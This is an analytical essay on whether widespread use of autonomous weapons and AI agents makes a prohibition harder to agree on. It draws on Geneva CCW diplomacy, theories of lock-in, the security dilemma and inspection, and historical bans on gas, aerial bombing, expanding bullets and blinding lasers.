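# Does wide use of autonomous weapons and AI agents close the chance to prohibit them?

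## The claim that wide use closes the chance to prohibit

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons in Geneva since 2014. Campaigners wanted a pre-emptive ban, which states would agree before armies used the weapons regularly, but they have not got one. Drones with growing autonomy now fly daily in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and in November 2026 states again failed to open treaty negotiations. Many of the diplomats and campaigners involved believe that a prohibition gets harder to agree as more armies come to rely on autonomous weapons, until it becomes impossible. People who want to prohibit some uses of civilian AI have the same worry. The belief is plausible but vague. Testing it requires some agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon, how much a prohibition would cover,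 and what it would mean for the chance to close.

### One drone flight

Suppose a soldier launches a small explosive drone against trucks on a supply road. The table describes the flight twice, once with a semi-autonomous weapon, which automates some functions while a person chooses the target, and once with an autonomous weapon.

| Stage | Semi-autonomous drone | Autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
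| Launch | The soldier decides to attack and sends the drone towards the road | The soldier decides to attack and sets an area and a type of target |
| Flight | The soldier steers by video, or software holds the course | Software holds the course |
| Choice of target | The soldier sees a truck on the screen and marks it | Software matches camera images to stored patterns and picks a truck |
| Final stretch | Software steers into the truck the soldier marked | Software steers into the truck it picked |

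Last-mile guidance is software that steers a drone through the final stretch to a target that a soldier has chosen. It keeps the drone on course when the radio link fails.

The two drones may be the same machine with different software. Armies also have a strong reason to move from remotely piloted drones to autonomous ones, as Paul Scharre explained in his Foreign Affairs essay *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024). A remotely piloted drone is useless without its operator, so the enemy jams the link or hunts for the operator. If the drone needs no link, the enemy has to find and destroy the drone itself.

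Real flights are harder to classify than the table suggests. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The academics Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, drawing on a New York Times report, wrote in Asia Times that the drone's programming sent it towards the station and that an AI system picked the precise target, probably propane tanks, on the approach. Whether a person or software chose the target depends on whether the target was the station or the tanks, and the definition alone does not settle that. How much autonomy the drones in Ukraine generally have is also disputed.

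Some older weapons fit the definition more easily. By Scharre's count, at least 30 countries operate air defences or vehicle-protection systems with modes that automatically detect and intercept incoming fire under human supervision. Militaries have had such systems since the 1980s, and a ban on all autonomous weapons would prohibit them too. Military AI is a much wider category than autonomous weapons because it includes planning and target-identification software that doesn't fire anything. One example is Lavender, a program that proposed people in Gaza as targets, according to a +972 Magazine report that Israel disputed.

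### The Geneva forum and the idea of red lines

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes it as a framework to which states have so far added five protocols on particular kinds of weapon; any party may propose another. The 1995 protocol prohibits blinding lasers, which no army had yet used. Under the CCW's consensus rule, a decision fails if any party objects. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) distinguishes this from unanimity, because a state may dislike much of a text and still let it pass. Ebo and Prizeman credit the rule with bringing militarily significant states into negotiations, including some that doubt the need for new law, but also blame it for slow progress. Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a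 group that favours a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia's objection in November 2026 was enough to change "negotiate" to "elaborate". States that lose patience can negotiate outside the CCW, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, or turn to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote.

Outside the military field, the nearest equivalent of a weapons ban is a red line, meaning a use or behaviour of AI that is off limits whatever its benefits. More than 200 politicians and scientists signed an open letter urging governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The letter does not demand particular lines, but Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines* lists three that it suggests: lethal autonomous weapons, the use of AI in nuclear warfare, and AI systems that replicate themselves autonomously. The first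 two are uses, so a ban would bind whoever deploys the system. Self-replication is a behaviour, so a ban would require developers to build systems that never do it, even on request. Self-replication matters most for AI agents, which use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. Companies are already using agents, so if wide use closes off prohibitions, the problem will extend beyond weapons.

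### How its holders put the claim

Scharre, who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, wrote in February 2024 that "the window to regulate autonomous weapons is closing fast". His evidence was the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone whose maker said it had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale, though nobody had independently verified this. He describes a competition in which one side automates to speed up its decisions, its rivals feel forced to do the same, and human control shrinks on all sides. Schwarz and Dorsey answer such arguments by saying that an adversary's conduct does not release a state from its own duties under the laws of war. They are right about the law, but Scharre's point is about what states will do under pressure.

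His account of why a total ban has failed so far gives less support to the claim that wide use closes the chance to prohibit. He argues that governments hesitate because the weapons are not fully developed, so their military value and harms are unknown, and states are reluctant to give up something potentially useful because of uncertain claims about future damage. If that is the obstacle, the period before use is also a bad time to seek a ban. Use would remove the uncertainty, either by showing that the weapons win battles or by showing that they kill the wrong people. Scharre expects their military value to be too great for a total ban, but he thinks states could still ban autonomous weapons that target people, before such weapons are widely used.

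Two months after his essay, Austria hosted delegates from 144 states in Vienna. Its foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, spoke of an "Oppenheimer Moment", after the physicist who helped to invent the atomic bomb and later argued for controls on nuclear arms. Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian diplomat in Geneva, explained the reasoning in an article for the military-ethics journal Ethik und Militär (*Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2024). He wrote that pre-emptive regulation was still possible, but that if states waited, the most technically advanced would present the others with a fait accompli, leaving a patchwork of national practices instead of a common rule. Austria told the UN Secretary-General in the same year that delay beyond 2026 would reduce the impact of a treaty, which is a weaker claim than saying that delay would prevent one.

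Alexander Kmentt, Austria's top disarmament official and the architect of the Vienna conference, told Tirone (2024), in *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes in Ukraine*, that classical arms control does not work for autonomous weapons because they are "a combination of dual-use technologies", with civilian as well as military applications, rather than a single weapon. That obstacle would exist even if no army had ever used such weapons. Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, predicted that countries will have to write new rules once the technology reaches armed groups and perhaps terrorists, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that wide use closes the chance to prohibit. He was describing a reactive ban, which states agree to after regular use has begun, usually in response to visible harm.

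UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), made the most prominent statement of the claim on 25 August 2026. In 2023 they had asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. They now asked states to start negotiating one, and warned that future generations would ask whether leaders had acted "before these weapons proliferated beyond control". Mélanie Régimbal of the UN disarmament office, presenting the appeal to the press, urged states to set boundaries before harmful practices become "entrenched and difficult to reverse", according to UN Geneva's record of the briefing, *Autonomous weapon controls*. This is lock-in, in which the costs and interests that build up around a technology in use make it hard to give up. Katja Creutz of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs also points to habit. In her view,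 the wars in Ukraine and Gaza serve as testing grounds that help make automated warfare normal.

These statements do not make clear how much autonomous weapons had been used by then. The ICRC's Laurent Gisel said at the same briefing that such weapons already exist, and an ICRC advocacy paper, *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, describes them as "spreading fast". But on the day of the appeal, Keaten (2026) noted in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed their use on the battlefield. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that activists were still saying in November that armed drones had struck targets independently only in select instances.

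So the claim has to be that wide use closes the window, not first use, and none of these statements gives a threshold for "wide". The window was said to be closing fast in February 2024. Common Dreams' *Experts Warn Window for International Regulation on Killer Robots Is 'Rapidly Shrinking'* reported that Spoljaric used those words at a UN meeting in May 2025, and in August 2026 the window was still open. Nobody can prove such a warning wrong unless the people giving it say beforehand what closure would look like. Most of these people were also trying to persuade governments to act. Their statements are good evidence of what well-informed officials fear, but hardly any evidence that bans become harder to agree on.

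### "Ban or bust"

Austria and the ICRC both favour a two-tier approach that would prohibit only some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ICRC would prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot predict and weapons that target people directly. It would restrict other autonomous weapons by type of target, area, duration and scale of use.

Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that the public debate hides this middle ground. He and a colleague found that policymakers are weighing binding treaties, political commitments and continued dialogue, and that they differ over whether to seek change all at once or in steps. Some fear that a modest agreement now would foreclose a stronger one later. If they are right, a weak deal could close the chance to prohibit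 these weapons just as wide use could. Others see even a non-binding text as a foundation for later law. Blanchard does not promise that a more nuanced debate would produce a deal, because states may agree on more than they realise or may have too many separate concerns to unite behind anything.

If he is right about the range of options, different prohibitions can have different windows. A ban on all autonomous weapons may have been unachievable since the first automatic air defences, while a ban on weapons that seek out and attack people could remain possible for years. A prohibition window is best understood as the period in which the states that matter could still accept, define and verify a ban on a particular technology or use.

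### Three ways for the window to close

The main military powers may no longer be willing to join a ban, and Scharre considers a ban without them meaningless. But by his own account, Russia and the United States already opposed a treaty before autonomous weapons were fully developed, so their refusal today is not evidence that use changed anything. The claim would be supported if a government that had backed a ban, or kept its options open, turned against it after its own forces fielded the weapons, and cited its reliance on them. It would be weakened if a power used the weapons and accepted limits anyway, or if its opposition was equally firm before and after. Recorded votes in the General Assembly are a better guide to such changes than outcomes in the CCW, where one objection blocks agreement just as twenty would. People also disagree about how many powers a treaty needs. Ebo and Prizeman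 think more flexible decision-making could plausibly win broad endorsement for some humanitarian rules, but that measures on the possession of nuclear weapons require the consent of the states concerned.

**Definition.** Wide use may make it impossible to draw a line between permitted and forbidden systems, which was already hard. Blanchard notes that states have not fully agreed on a definition after more than a decade of talks, and SIPRI records that they still debate which systems to prohibit and which only to restrict. The claim would gain support if a distinction that diplomats once found workable could not be applied to systems in service, or if drafts began to exempt whatever armies already own. It would lose support if real cases, such as the drone at the petrol station, helped states agree on wording that they could not settle in the abstract. AI agents raise the same difficulty.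 A line against self-replication is clear on paper, but it is harder to say where the forbidden behaviour starts when an agent's ordinary job includes copying software to new servers.

**Compliance.** Wide use may leave states unable to check whether others obey a ban, or to withdraw the technology. Checking looks hard with or without wide use, because the outside of a drone does not reveal whether a person or a program chose its target, so the difficulty alone is weak evidence for the claim. Stronger evidence would be the loss of a means of control that once existed, for instance if production moved from a few known factories to thousands of workshops, or if armies stopped training the pilots they would need to go back. A working inspection method, perhaps based on flight logs, would count against the claim, as would any army that gave up an autonomous function already in service. Autonomy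 is in one respect easier to withdraw than landmines, which someone has to dig up one by one, because a software update can remove it from a drone, though an army could restore it overnight in the same way.

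## Theory: how adoption changes the case for a ban

The fear that a ban will come either too early or too late is older than autonomous weapons. Its best-known statement is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. He argued that governments could easily change a technology while it is new, but nobody then knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Wide use reveals the harms, but by then companies, workers and other technologies have adapted to it, and changing it is slow and expensive. The early lack of knowledge about harms matches Scharre's explanation of why states have hesitated so far.

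If Collingridge is right, pre-emptive bans should fail because there is too little evidence of harm, and reactive bans because the technology has become too hard to give up. The first prediction depends on how much people can foresee. The harm from a laser built to blind soldiers is obvious, which may be why states could agree on a pre-emptive ban. The harm from an autonomous drone depends on how often its software mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one, and trials can't establish that rate for a real battlefield. There may also be a middle period when the evidence is good enough and the technology can still be given up. Collingridge thought control was possible, and he advised governments to keep technologies easy to correct, which for an army might mean keeping its drone pilots trained.

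### Lock-in

An army that fields autonomous weapons budgets for them and plans its operations around them. It trains fewer people for the work that software now does. Suppliers build factories and hire staff, which gives them a reason to lobby against a ban. If the weapons were later banned, the army would have to buy a substitute and train people to use it, and it would be weaker in the meantime. Resistance to a ban should therefore grow with the amount spent on things that have no other use, and only loosely with the number of flights. An army that maintains its older methods should find it easier to accept a ban.

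Air defence has a long record of this. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study produced with the campaign group Drone Wars UK, describes how the US Army came to rely on the automatic mode of the Patriot, a missile system that shoots down aircraft and other missiles. Between the Gulf War of 1991 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Army grew so confident in that mode that it trained Patriot crews less and staffed them with less experienced people. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire on one of them, a British Tornado jet.

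The Patriot also has a mode in which the crew takes part in each decision, so the Army could have given up the automatic mode without scrapping any launchers. But it was short of people who could work without that mode. For some tasks, no amount of training would let people replace the automation. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent many years on the Patriot at the US Army Research Laboratory, considers intercepting a ballistic missile too complex and too fast for direct human participation. A ban on automation for that task would remove the defence. A pilot can attack a truck with a drone as long as the radio link holds, so lock-in for drones should be strongest where jamming is heaviest.

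### The security dilemma

Even an army with little invested in autonomous weapons has to think about its rivals. The American political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbour can't be sure the weapons are for defence, so it arms too. Both end up poorer and no safer, and this can happen even if neither wants a war.

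A state that joins a ban before anyone fields autonomous weapons risks a rival cheating later. Once the rival has trained units in service, the state must forgo the weapons while the rival is still armed, and trust it to disarm. In theory, governments will therefore turn against a ban when their rivals field the weapons, even if their own forces have none. Survey experiments can test whether the public reacts the same way by telling some respondents that a rival already uses the weapons.

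Jervis thought the security dilemma was mildest when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones and defence has the advantage. On that reasoning, a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles should alarm neighbouring states less than a drone that hunts vehicles, and states should find it easier to restrict the drone. The dilemma also gives states a reason to want a ban, because both sides would gain if both held back.

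### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspection ought to remove the fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked why states so seldom agree to it. Their mathematical model has one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. If the watcher detects cheating, the deal collapses. A deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth W − V, where W is what the state could get from a conflict once armed and V is what it would get if the deal collapsed. The left-hand side is the expected punishment. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the watcher can offer this saving as a reward for compliance. The probability that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded is τ. The factor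 δ, which is less than 1, discounts the future.

More intrusive inspection raises τ and so deters cheating. But inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. A deal is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough openness to reassure the inspecting side.

Coe and Vaynman compare countries and weapons and do not directly study the years before and after adoption, but their model suggests what adoption would do. They conclude that the faster and more reliably a state can arm, the more closely others must monitor it. An army could quickly restore an autonomous function it had switched off, so its rivals would demand more openness after it fielded autonomous weapons than before. If many of those weapons ran the same targeting software, the army could also safely allow less openness, because an inspector who read the code would learn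 how to fool them all.

In the model, a deal would also be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspections revealed nothing of military use. Military value alone would then not rule out a deal, although Scharre expects it to defeat a total ban. Coe and Vaynman also point out that limiting a state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because cheating shifts the balance of power less. Wide use of autonomous weapons might rule out a total ban but still leave a numerical cap possible.

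History fits the argument fairly well. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that general arms limits would have required because it feared they would expose its weaknesses. The naval powers did limit large warships, which spies could count. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to its belief that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. These cases show that officials worried about espionage, but it is harder to show that they would have reached agreement without that worry, particularly in Iraq, where the two governments had many other reasons for hostility.

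### Weapons that resemble civilian products

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), extended this reasoning by asking which technologies make inspection hardest. They rate each technology on distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. States need more intrusive inspections when military and civilian versions look alike, and inspectors see more secrets when the technology is widely used.

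States can usually cope with either of these problems alone. Nuclear plants for bombs and for electricity look alike, but they are few and isolated, so governments let inspectors in. Armies use tanks for many purposes, but tanks are easy to tell from civilian vehicles, so the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe could restrict when and where inspectors went. A technology with both problems falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where they expect almost every attempt at agreement to fail.

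They examined 24 technologies over 29 periods, because several changed category. The changes are the most useful evidence on adoption:

- **Space technology** entered the dead zone around 1970. Early satellites were few and easy to identify, and in 1967 the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit without any provision for inspection. Later, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and both armies and businesses came to depend on satellites. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.
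- **Drones** entered it in 2006. Commercial competition made small drones cheap, and many military models now look the same as civilian ones.
- **Long-range rockets** became easier to control. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. Once the missiles went into underground silos, American analysts could tell them apart, and limits followed in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman give more of the credit to better American surveillance.

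Adoption can make a technology easier or harder to regulate, depending on whether it makes the military version look less or more like the civilian one. A purpose-built autonomous aircraft might become easier to regulate as armies deploy it in recognisable units, but a hobby drone with added targeting software would not.

The evidence for the dead zone itself is thinner than the number of cases suggests. Vaynman and Volpe classified the 29 periods themselves and placed only five in the dead zone. One is motor vehicles, which they count as strong support even though their summary lists no attempt to limit them. Another is biological weapons, on which states did conclude a treaty, though without verification. They consider that treaty flawed, but campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons might gladly accept one like it.

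Their framework also concerns the line between military and civilian uses, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons must separate military drones that choose their own targets from those that leave the choice to a soldier. That line is probably harder to verify, since the two kinds of drone may differ only in software. For military AI in general, Vaynman and Volpe predict that attempts at control will face "insurmountable challenges", because states will refuse to disclose code that also runs in their other weapons and commercial products. A red line for AI agents would face a similar problem if the permitted and forbidden versions share the same underlying model.

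They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of possession. Other governments can see what a weapon does, although they can respond only after the damage is done. The 1925 Geneva Protocol took this approach by banning the battlefield use of chemical and biological weapons. But an attack on a petrol station may look the same whether a soldier or a program chose the target. Regulating behaviour would therefore work better for a rule about which targets are off limits than for a rule about who chooses them.

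### When practice sets the standard

Use may also change what states want to forbid. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is right, from procedural norms, which concern what works. Scholars usually study how states debate a fundamental norm, such as a human right, and then write procedures to carry it out. Bode and Huelss argue that procedures also shape fundamental norms. Engineers and soldiers adopt a procedure because it is efficient, it becomes routine, and officials come to regard it as proper without having debated it. Diplomats who later try to define acceptable human control must either accept the routine or condemn weapons already in service. The standard states agree on is therefore likely to drift towards existing practice.

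Practice can also destroy a rule that states have already agreed on. Bode and Huelss (2017) give the example of unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War, which undermined accepted norms of conduct.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms* (2022) draws on the record of air defences. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 such systems. In automatic mode, several short-range ones can fire about six seconds after detecting a target. The operator supervises and may abort the attack, but Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate in that time. Since 1987 American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile-defence system uses lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley thinks the Army can satisfy this requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

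The most telling evidence comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty. In 2020 it wrote that Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships, seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control. Its reasons were that the systems fire at munitions instead of people, in fairly controlled settings, and that a human can override them. Bode and Watts disagree, and regard such acceptance as part of the problem, but the campaign may be drawing a considered and sensible distinction. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that human involvement sometimes makes results worse, and gives ship self-defence as an example.

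Showing that practice lowered the standard would require knowing what officials considered acceptable before these systems spread, and the catalogue documents the systems much better than it documents officials' opinions. It does show that a ban on all autonomous weapons would now have to overcome forty years of established practice. It is weaker evidence about drones that attack people, because no comparable practice existed for them when the Geneva talks began.

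### How use can help a ban

Bode and Huelss also offer support for the opposite argument. They note that chemical and nuclear weapons were comprehensively regulated and stigmatized only after armies had used them in the world wars. They quote the political scientist Denise Garcia, who wrote that "history works against preventive norm making" because states usually react to technology instead of anticipating it.

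Once autonomous weapons are in use, supporters of a ban can point to casualties instead of forecasts, which answers the objection that the danger is speculative. This helps their case only if investigators can establish what happened and people blame the autonomy. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, equipped with the highly automated Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Bode and Watts find that explanations of such disasters tend to focus on human error. Human error did play a part in this one, since the crew disregarded correct information on their displays. The Patriot incidents of 2003 are a clearer case against automation, and an Army review criticised "blind faith in technology". Such failures have changed some operating practices but have not led states to reconsider automation in air defence, which suggests that harm alone leads more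 readily to better procedures than to prohibitions.

A ban also needs people who can turn the harm into political pressure. Victims can testify, campaigners can link the weapon to images of injured civilians, and governments that keep it begin to lose standing. Landmines are the usual example of this stigma. The stigma depends on whom the weapon hurts and whether outsiders sympathise with them, so civilian deaths in a city should do more for a ban than the deaths of soldiers in a trench. For the same reason, a ban on weapons that target people should have a better chance than one that also covers missile defences.

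Use may also improve definitions. Bode and Watts derive conditions for meaningful control from the failures of air defences. An operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice instead of just trusting it. Diplomats could turn these conditions into treaty language more easily than an abstract idea of autonomy. Before weapons are in use, governments can more easily choose definitions that exclude them. In 2017 Britain reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent", which in Bode and Huelss's view arguably excluded the weapons that armies were likely to field soon. Use makes such definitions harder to defend, but it also gives governments a stronger motive to write them, because they then have weapons to protect.

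Finally, use may show that a weapon brings little military gain. After the Gulf War, official figures credited the Patriot with destroying 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report put the true figure below 9 per cent. Despite this finding, the publicised success helped lead the Army to use the Patriot's automatic mode in 2003. Poor performance makes a ban easier to accept only if decision-makers learn of it and believe it, and both the manufacturer and the army that bought the weapon have reasons to resist that conclusion.

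### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. They show how these mechanisms can combine in one government's decision. Suppose its net gain from joining a ban is

(gain from rivals' restraint × share expected to comply) − military use forgone − replacement cost + stigma avoided

| | Before fielding | After fielding | After a scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from rivals' restraint | 6 | 6 | 6 |
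| Share expected to comply | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Military use forgone | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Replacement cost | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stigma avoided | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Net gain from joining** | **1.6** | **−2.6** | **0.4** |

Before fielding, the government gains from joining, since 6 × 0.6 − 2 = 1.6. Fielding turns this into a loss of 2.6. Of the 4.2 fall, greater military value accounts for 2, lower trust in rivals for 1.2 and the cost of a replacement for 1. No single change explains the refusal, because reversing any one of them still leaves a loss. Reversing the change in military value together with either of the others restores a gain. A scandal that added a reputational loss of 3 for refusing would be just enough to bring the government back, but a loss of 2.5 would not.

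Negotiators can influence expected compliance more directly than the other terms. Before fielding the weapons, the government would join if it expected more than a third of its rivals to comply. After fielding them, it would join only if it expected more than five-sixths to comply. Good verification could still raise its expectations that far, but Coe and Vaynman argue that verification gets harder to accept when inspectors would learn too much. A narrower ban could also persuade the government to join. If the ban covered only weapons that target people, and the government gave up military use worth 1 instead of 4, joining would be worth 0.4 even without a scandal, provided the other terms stayed the same.

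This result depends heavily on the assumption that the weapons become twice as valuable to the government that owns them while the gain from rivals' restraint stays at 6. If autonomous weapons prove more effective than expected, they are also more dangerous in enemy hands, so rivals' restraint would be worth more. If that gain also doubled, to 12, the result after fielding would be −0.2 instead of −2.6. If expected compliance also stayed at 0.6, the result would be 2.2, higher than before fielding. Proof that the weapons work can therefore strengthen the case for a ban, as long as governments trust one another to keep it.

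The formula leaves out the security risks of inspection, unless one subtracts them separately. It also counts all of the rivals' restraint as a benefit of joining, although some rivals might hold back whether or not the government joined. If they did, it could stay out, benefit from their restraint and keep its own weapons. A positive result also doesn't guarantee a treaty. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* cites the economist Thomas Schelling's point that adversaries may share an interest in a deal and still fight over its terms.

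Governments may also want different things from the same agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration sought a mix of disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side when it negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A power that is ahead in autonomous weapons might accept a limit that preserves its lead, regardless of the formula's result for a total ban. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. So even if wide use has closed the chance for a ban, that chance might return for reasons unrelated to the weapons.

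## Historical comparison: weapons banned before use and after use

If wide use closes the chance to prohibit a weapon, pre-emptive bans should have succeeded more often than reactive ones. History offers enough cases for a rough check. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) surveys attempts at arms control from ancient India to the present, and was published before Scharre warned in 2024 that the chance to prohibit autonomous weapons was closing. It counts an attempt as successful if states actually held back, regardless of what they had signed.

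The table lists the cases most relevant to timing. The ratings of military value are rough, and hindsight may bias them.

| Case | Before or after regular use | Military value at the time | Outcome | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives dropped from balloons (1899) | Before | Low, but expected to rise | Leading air powers declined to renew it | Five years |
| Gas shells (1899) | Before | Unknown | Broken in the First World War | About 15 years |
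| Expanding bullets (1899) | After limited use, by Britain in its colonies | Modest, since ordinary bullets could replace them | Armies mostly comply | Over a century |
| Chemical weapons (1925 and 1993) | After | Low against troops with masks | Largely kept in the Second World War; several later breaches | A century, with breaches |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships (1930 and 1936) | After | High | Collapsed in the Second World War | Nine years |
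| Blinding lasers (1995) | Before | Low | No known use in war | 31 years so far |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | After | Moderate, and higher for states that fear invasion | Most states joined, but not the United States, Russia or China | 29 years so far; five members have left |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | After | Moderate | Over 100 members, but not the largest military powers | 18 years so far; one member has left |
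| Ozone-destroying gases (1987) | After | None, but high commercial value | Production has nearly ended | 39 years so far |

### Balloons and aircraft

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons for five years, though Britain refused to join. Nobody could aim well from a balloon, and delegates feared that crews would drift over the front and bomb undefended towns. They set a time limit because they expected more accurate airships soon.

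By the second Hague conference, in 1907, the ban had expired and the Wright brothers had flown. Governments had also changed sides. Britain now wanted the ban renewed because it feared that aircraft would threaten the navy it relied on. France, Germany and Italy, which were ahead in aviation, did not want it renewed. The conference renewed the declaration, but it had little effect because the leading air powers did not join. An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911, and in the opening weeks of the First World War a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians.

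The ban therefore failed before anyone had bombed from an aeroplane. The governments that abandoned it had no bomber fleets to protect and had spent little on building them. They abandoned it because they expected aircraft to become valuable. Britain's change of mind shows that expectations can also lead states to support a ban, if they think a new weapon will hurt them more than it helps.

Governments later tried to limit how armies used aircraft. When war broke out in 1939, Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal to spare civilians. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that existing law protected only undefended cities. Britain and Germany were more careful with each other until 24 August 1940, when German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both sides were soon attacking cities deliberately. Scharre and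 Lamberth put much of the blame on the form of the rule. It allowed some bombing and forbade the rest, so a navigation error looked like a decision to escalate. If an autonomous weapon hit the wrong target, an enemy would also be unsure whether the strike was deliberate.

### Poison gas

The 1899 conference also banned shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, although nobody had yet made any. Captain Alfred Mahan, an American delegate, objected that people had always called new weapons barbarous and armies had eventually adopted them. The military lawyer Sean Watts uses the remark as the epigraph to *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015).

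Mahan was soon right about gas. French troops threw tear-gas grenades in August 1914, and the gas drifted away. Germany fired 3,000 shells of chemical irritant at British troops that October and 18,000 tear-gas shells at Russian troops in January 1915, also without effect. Then, on 22 April 1915, German soldiers near Ypres opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry it. The cloud killed or injured about 6,000 French troops. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered only gas delivered by projectiles. Within months Britain was using chlorine too, and by the end of the war the armies had fired 66 million gas shells.

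Gas did little to decide the First World War. It killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead, and it killed few people who had protective gear. In 1925 the Geneva Protocol again banned the use of chemical weapons, although many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. During the Second World War the main powers each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but hardly used chemical weapons on the battlefield. Japan did use some against China, which had none to retaliate with.

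Poison gas is the strongest case against the claim that wide use closes the chance to prohibit a weapon. A pre-emptive ban broke down in the First World War, but a ban adopted after gas had been used on an enormous scale largely held through the Second World War, even though that war was worse. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the difference to what armies had learned. In 1915 both sides were desperate to break a stalemate and thought gas might do it. By 1939 they knew that gas would not change the result and that the enemy would retaliate in kind.

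Low military value can't be the whole explanation, because both sides were already bombing cities, where gas would have devastated unprotected civilians. Fear of retaliation must have mattered more there, and the simplicity of the rule also mattered. Thomas Schelling argued that enemies could recognise "no gas" as a line without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Leaders could also enforce the rule on their own side by keeping the stocks under central control. That would be harder with small drones, which junior soldiers launch every day.

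The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention went further and required members to destroy their stocks under inspection. By 2022 inspectors had verified the destruction of 99 per cent of declared stocks. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Lena Trabucco of the University of Copenhagen credits the inspectors and near-universal condemnation with turning a weak treaty into a taboo. But both sides used gas in the Iran–Iraq war, before either had joined the convention, and Syria used it after joining. Still, states were able to agree on a complete ban 78 years after gas was used at Ypres.

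The third weapon that the 1899 conference banned was the expanding bullet, which flattens inside the body and makes a larger wound. Britain was already using such bullets in colonial wars and defended them at the conference, but it accepted the ban in 1907. Armies have mostly complied since, even though police forces and hunters routinely use expanding bullets. Of the three banned weapons, armies gave up for good only the one that was already in service. They lost little by doing so, because an ordinary bullet does nearly the same job.

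### Blinding lasers

Supporters of a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons prefer to cite blinding lasers. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on these lasers in 1986, but for years most governments dismissed them as science fiction. In early 1995 manufacturers advertised two models that soldiers could use against people. The United States, which had resisted a ban, cancelled its own programme that year, and in October the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a protocol banning blinding lasers.

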